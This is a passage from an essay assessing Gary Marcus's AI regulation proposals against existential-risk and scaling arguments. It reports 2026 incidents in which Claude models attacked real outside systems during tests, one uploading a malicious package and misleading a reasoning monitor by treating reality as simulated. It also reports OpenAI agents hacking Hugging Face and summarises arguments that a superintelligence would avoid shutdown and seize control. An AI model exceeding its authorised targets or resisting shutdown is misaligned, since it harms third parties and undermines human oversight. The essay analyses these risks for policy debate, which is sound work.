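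A joint medical project could build trust between the two countries, but it would not stop either from training more powerful LLMs. A pause would need a separate agreement and a way for each side to check that the other was complying. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, judged that neither country was ready to slow down, although they thought the two had plenty to discuss. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

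In July, Marcus wrote that Chinese models had almost caught up with American ones, 观察者网 reports. He cited Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model that anyone can download, and concluded that neither country could win. If he is right, a mutual pause should be easier to negotiate, since it would not lock in a large American lead. But a pause by the United States alone, or a boycott that caught on only there, would be riskier because China could move ahead quickly.

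In the July post he also opposed using regulation to shut out Chinese competitors, saying it would raise prices, hold back innovation and hurt American start-ups. This fits his earlier warning about regulatory capture, since rules made in the name of safety can protect established companies from foreign rivals as well as new domestic ones.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and have a board committee at each company study the auditors' reports.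 Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

Congress had still done little, even though Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all said in September that AI development needed to slow down. Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, described Congress as inactive and reported that state and city governments were considering their own rules.

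On October 5, Marcus called for more regulation in an interview with Fox Business. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus considered both self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient and warned that AI would lead to deaths.

The accord's external auditor resembles part of Marcus's 2023 program, but this auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An honest auditor can therefore confirm that a company has met an easy standard it set for itself. Marcus had asked for outside experts with the legal authority to examine the AI system itself and demand more evidence before a large release.

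### Which proposals depend on his view of LLMs

Most of Marcus's proposals would still make sense if he were wrong about LLMs and companies soon made them reliable without adding symbolic parts.

| Proposal | If LLMs became reliable |
|---|---|
| Outside review and safety cases | Still needed to show that a particular system is reliable |
| Audits and transparency | Still needed to find faults and changes after release |
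| Liability | Still needed, especially for deliberate misuse |
| A national agency | Still useful for coordinating the rules |
| Paying to train on copyrighted work | Unaffected, since it concerns fair payment |
| The cut-off for black-box systems | Still a barrier, unless LLMs could also identify their sources |
| Funding for AI that reasons about values | Less urgent, as LLMs might do the job |
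| A pause on generative AI | No longer justified by unreliability |

The principle behind the cut-off, that creators deserve credit and payment, has nothing to do with neural networks. But the three-year deadline is reasonable only if developers can replace today's black boxes with more transparent systems by then. Otherwise, the rule would mainly deny LLMs access to copyrighted work, even when companies were willing to pay for it.

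A pause limited to generative AI also assumes that the danger comes from having an LLM at the core. A very capable system of another kind could be just as dangerous if its designers gave it a bad goal or too much access. Marcus's definition of incorrigible AI avoids this problem because it depends on whether people can trust a system, not on how it works. A pause based on that definition would cover an untrustworthy hybrid but exempt an LLM that people could trust.

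The research funding Marcus wants also rests on his technical views, but justifying it takes much less evidence than justifying a pause. A government that gave him only a one-in-five chance of being right about LLMs might still fund work on alternatives, since it would lose only the grant money if he were wrong. A mistaken pause could delay new medicines and scientific results for years.

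## Disputes over which AI risks matter

Marcus's view of the danger from AI lies between those of two groups that disagree with him. People concerned about existential risk think AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Scaling optimists expect more data, computing power and training to remove most of the faults he complains about. A long pause in AI development is easier to justify if it might prevent human extinction than if it would only prevent a series of faulty products.

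### The case for existential risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case for extinction risk from AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they hold that AI companies are trying to build systems smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. The book's claim covers only superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" by people who understand AI about as well as they do now.

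Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers adjust a network until it behaves as they want, but don't choose the drives that produce the behavior. Evolution similarly selected humans for having children, and humans went on to invent contraception. A superintelligence might therefore have goals its makers never intended. Whatever those goals were, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown would probably help it achieve them, so it could become dangerous without being hostile to people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to win any conflict with people. They also think engineers, who normally learn from their failures, would not survive the first failure of this kind.

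Yudkowsky has little faith in the response either. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes his remark, from a 2022 post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, divides his own case into three claims about artificial superintelligence (ASI): "Godlike ASI is coming soon", "We won't align the first ASIs" and "Even with aligned ASI, the equilibrium is lethal". The last claim means that even if alignment were solved, people might not survive in a world full of obedient superintelligences.

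Some people who make such warnings have worked on AI at the leading companies. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, testified to the New York City Council on October 5. Izaguirre quotes him as saying that, on the current path, it is "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" and that this "could end in human extinction". He gave no probability for extinction.

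Some of these insiders warn about future models. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Yet in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he considered most current LLMs "pretty well aligned" and was worried about future ones. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) expects that people may be living alongside agents smarter than any human within a couple of years. He warns that these agents may have drives no human overseer shares and abilities nobody can effectively constrain.

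### Extinction or catastrophe

Marcus reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the Times Literary Supplement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a short post introducing the review, he advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." His main argument against extinction is that humans are resilient, genetically varied and spread around the world. He thinks that if machines tried to take over, people would fight back and some would die, but humanity would survive.

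Marcus repeated this in his September 2026 essay on boycotting generative AI, writing that "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster for humanity. He does fear catastrophes such as AI-generated pathogens, wars that AI-generated disinformation starts or makes worse, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. In Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025), the two argued over whether p(doom) was about 50% or less than 1%.

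A simple model shows why dispersion helps. Suppose a disaster strikes 100 isolated communities, and each has an independent 5% chance of surviving. The chance that none survives is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

Killing 95% of people is much easier than killing everyone. This is a good reason to doubt that humans would go extinct from war or from a natural epidemic, which doesn't target survivors.

This argument is weaker against an intelligent opponent, because the communities' chances of survival would no longer be independent. Whatever destroyed one could be used on the next, and a superintelligence that controlled industry could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Large numbers and a wide range have not always protected other species. Billions of passenger pigeons lived in North America in the early 19th century, but hunting and forest clearing had wiped them out by 1914. Unlike pigeons, humans can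 organize a defense, but it might not help much against an opponent that was far better at planning.

How much the resilience argument has to prove depends on the other steps. In rough terms,

P(extinction) = a × b × c

where a is the chance that someone builds superintelligence in the period considered, b is the chance that it then turns against human interests, and c is the chance that everyone dies as a result. If all three are 80%, the chance of extinction is 51%, close to the higher figure in the debate. Someone who accepted the first two numbers but wanted a total below 1% would have to put c below 1.6%. That is a lot of confidence in human resilience against something nobody has ever seen. If a were only 10%, however, c could be as high as 12.5%.

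Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes Marcus's response to Coxon's warnings in September. Marcus disagreed about timing and thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but he found the account of thinking inside the labs "disconcerting (and plausible)". He also complained that most people in AI who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting.

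Josh Marshall, who wrote the Talking Points Memo article, adds that nobody has a sound basis for putting numbers on such events. Some people who take loss of control very seriously largely agree. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of the subject "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to seize control. This is as much a problem for an estimate below 1% as for Hubinger's 10% and Shapira's 50%.

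The resilience argument also leaves out part of existential risk. Humanity could survive in large numbers and still permanently lose control of its future, the outcome Coxon called more likely than not. People fighting back from scattered refuges would have avoided extinction but might not recover their institutions. If the dystopia Marcus fears were permanent, it would also count as an existential catastrophe, and his position would be closer to Coxon's than the debate figures suggest.

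For some decisions, the exact probability of catastrophe hardly matters. At the New York hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked company representatives to quantify the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer was right that even 1% is far too high, but regulators would still need a way to tell whether a safeguard had lowered the risk.

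### Too unreliable or too capable

Marcus says the problem with current and near-future machines is that they are too unreliable to trust and people are giving them too much power, not that they are "too smart." He disputed Coxon's claim that no AI system can be controlled, saying it was true only of generative AI. Existential-risk advocates answer that a reliable reasoner with the wrong goal, hybrid or not, would be more dangerous than an erratic one because a planner that rarely makes mistakes is harder to stop.

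A hybrid could avoid part of this problem, because its designers could write the goal down instead of relying on training to produce it. But they could still write the wrong goal, or one with a loophole that only a very good planner would find. And if the hybrid had an LLM at its core, Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about drives nobody chose would still apply to the LLM.

The catastrophes Marcus himself lists also require capable AI. A chatbot that often gets biology wrong is little help to someone designing a pathogen. The danger comes from a model that is good at the task but inconsistent about refusing it, which neither unreliability nor excessive intelligence alone describes well.

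### The 2026 incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Researchers later reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the setting was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

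Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It was much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized. A third model, which Anthropic had not released, stopped after identifying the target as real. That may have been chance, since it continued in most of the reruns.

Anthropic blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing its task. The company found no attempt to hide evidence and no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise.

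Marcus's reading fits Opus 4.7 well, because the model made a bad assumption and almost never checked it. It fits Mythos 5 less well, because random error would not explain why that model kept misreading the evidence in ways that let it continue, and it worked skillfully enough to do real damage. Existential-risk advocates can point to that persistence as an early form of what they fear. But these models were pursuing a task people had given them, so the incidents are not evidence of hidden long-term aims.

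Better obedience might not have prevented the attacks. The models were told to find a secret on a target machine, but not which systems were off limits. A hybrid that followed the same instructions perfectly but held the same false belief about the internet could have attacked the same companies. An enforced list of permitted targets would have helped, and Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents. This supports Marcus's case for strict external limits more than his case for a different kind of reasoner.

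Anthropic also tested a monitor that read each model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behavior. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior in tests.

Hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in a separate incident that Benton considers more severe than any of Anthropic's. He thinks Anthropic avoided something similar partly through luck.

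An outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives more weight to capability. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their fairly light review covered only the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it.

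If the risk is low because models have limited capability, more capable models will be more dangerous unless their safeguards or alignment also improve. Existential-risk advocates have long argued this. Marcus can accept it too, since it implies that nobody should rely on the models' good behavior. But it fits poorly with his view that machines being "too smart" is not the issue.

That protection may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk from AI that automates research, including AI research. It judged that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

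### Whether reliability comes with scale

Scaling optimists start from a striking regularity. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that an LLM's prediction error L falls smoothly as developers use more computing power C for training:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Increasing computing power tenfold lowers the error by about 11%, provided that the model and its data grow too. Sam Altman wrote in his 2025 essay *Three Observations* that spending more brings "continuous and predictable gains". He had told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI's models were becoming more accurate.

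LLMs have improved greatly since then, and anyone who had expected them to stall in 2023 would have been badly wrong. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, and reported a best score of 8% in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools.

Scale was only one cause of the improvement. Developers have also changed how they train models, and the newer score depended on tools. The blurb for Marcus's World Science Festival conversation calls "just scale it" a hypothesis that the field is quietly abandoning. Some of the tools would count as symbolic parts under a broad definition of neurosymbolic AI, so both sides can claim some credit.

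A model can also score well on hard questions without being reliable, since reliability includes getting easy things right every time. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. In an open-ended research task, it also made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

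In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots ordinary questions about voting logistics, and 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. NPR reported error rates of one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

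These results are bad for voters, but they don't isolate the effect of scaling. Election rules change, so a chatbot's accuracy may depend heavily on whether it looks up the current ones. The large differences between products suggest that such design choices matter. A single month's results also cannot test scaling optimists' prediction that chatbots will improve.

In Anthropic's follow-up to the hacking incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of its test. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, engaged in the same kinds of behavior about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects that changes to training explain part of the improvement, and it found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

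This is good news for scaling optimists, who expect training to help, but 30% is still terrible. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a real one, though they might also behave worse. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training makes models safer or only teaches them to do well on alignment tests.

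### Marcus's warning about elections

In 2023 Marcus told the Senate that outsiders would use generative AI to affect elections and that "democracy itself is threatened". People did use it in the many national elections of 2024, but researchers found little sign that it changed the results.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intent to deceive in half of their cases. In the deceptive cases, they judged that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of that year's US presidential election, though they thought it had amplified other disinformation and inflamed political debate. These studies do not rule out a small effect, which would be hard to detect, but they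 count against the more alarming version of Marcus's warning.

Later experiments give more reason for concern. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of around ten points. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

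In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 LLMs on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A model trained this way could be both more capable and less reliable for someone trying to win votes dishonestly.
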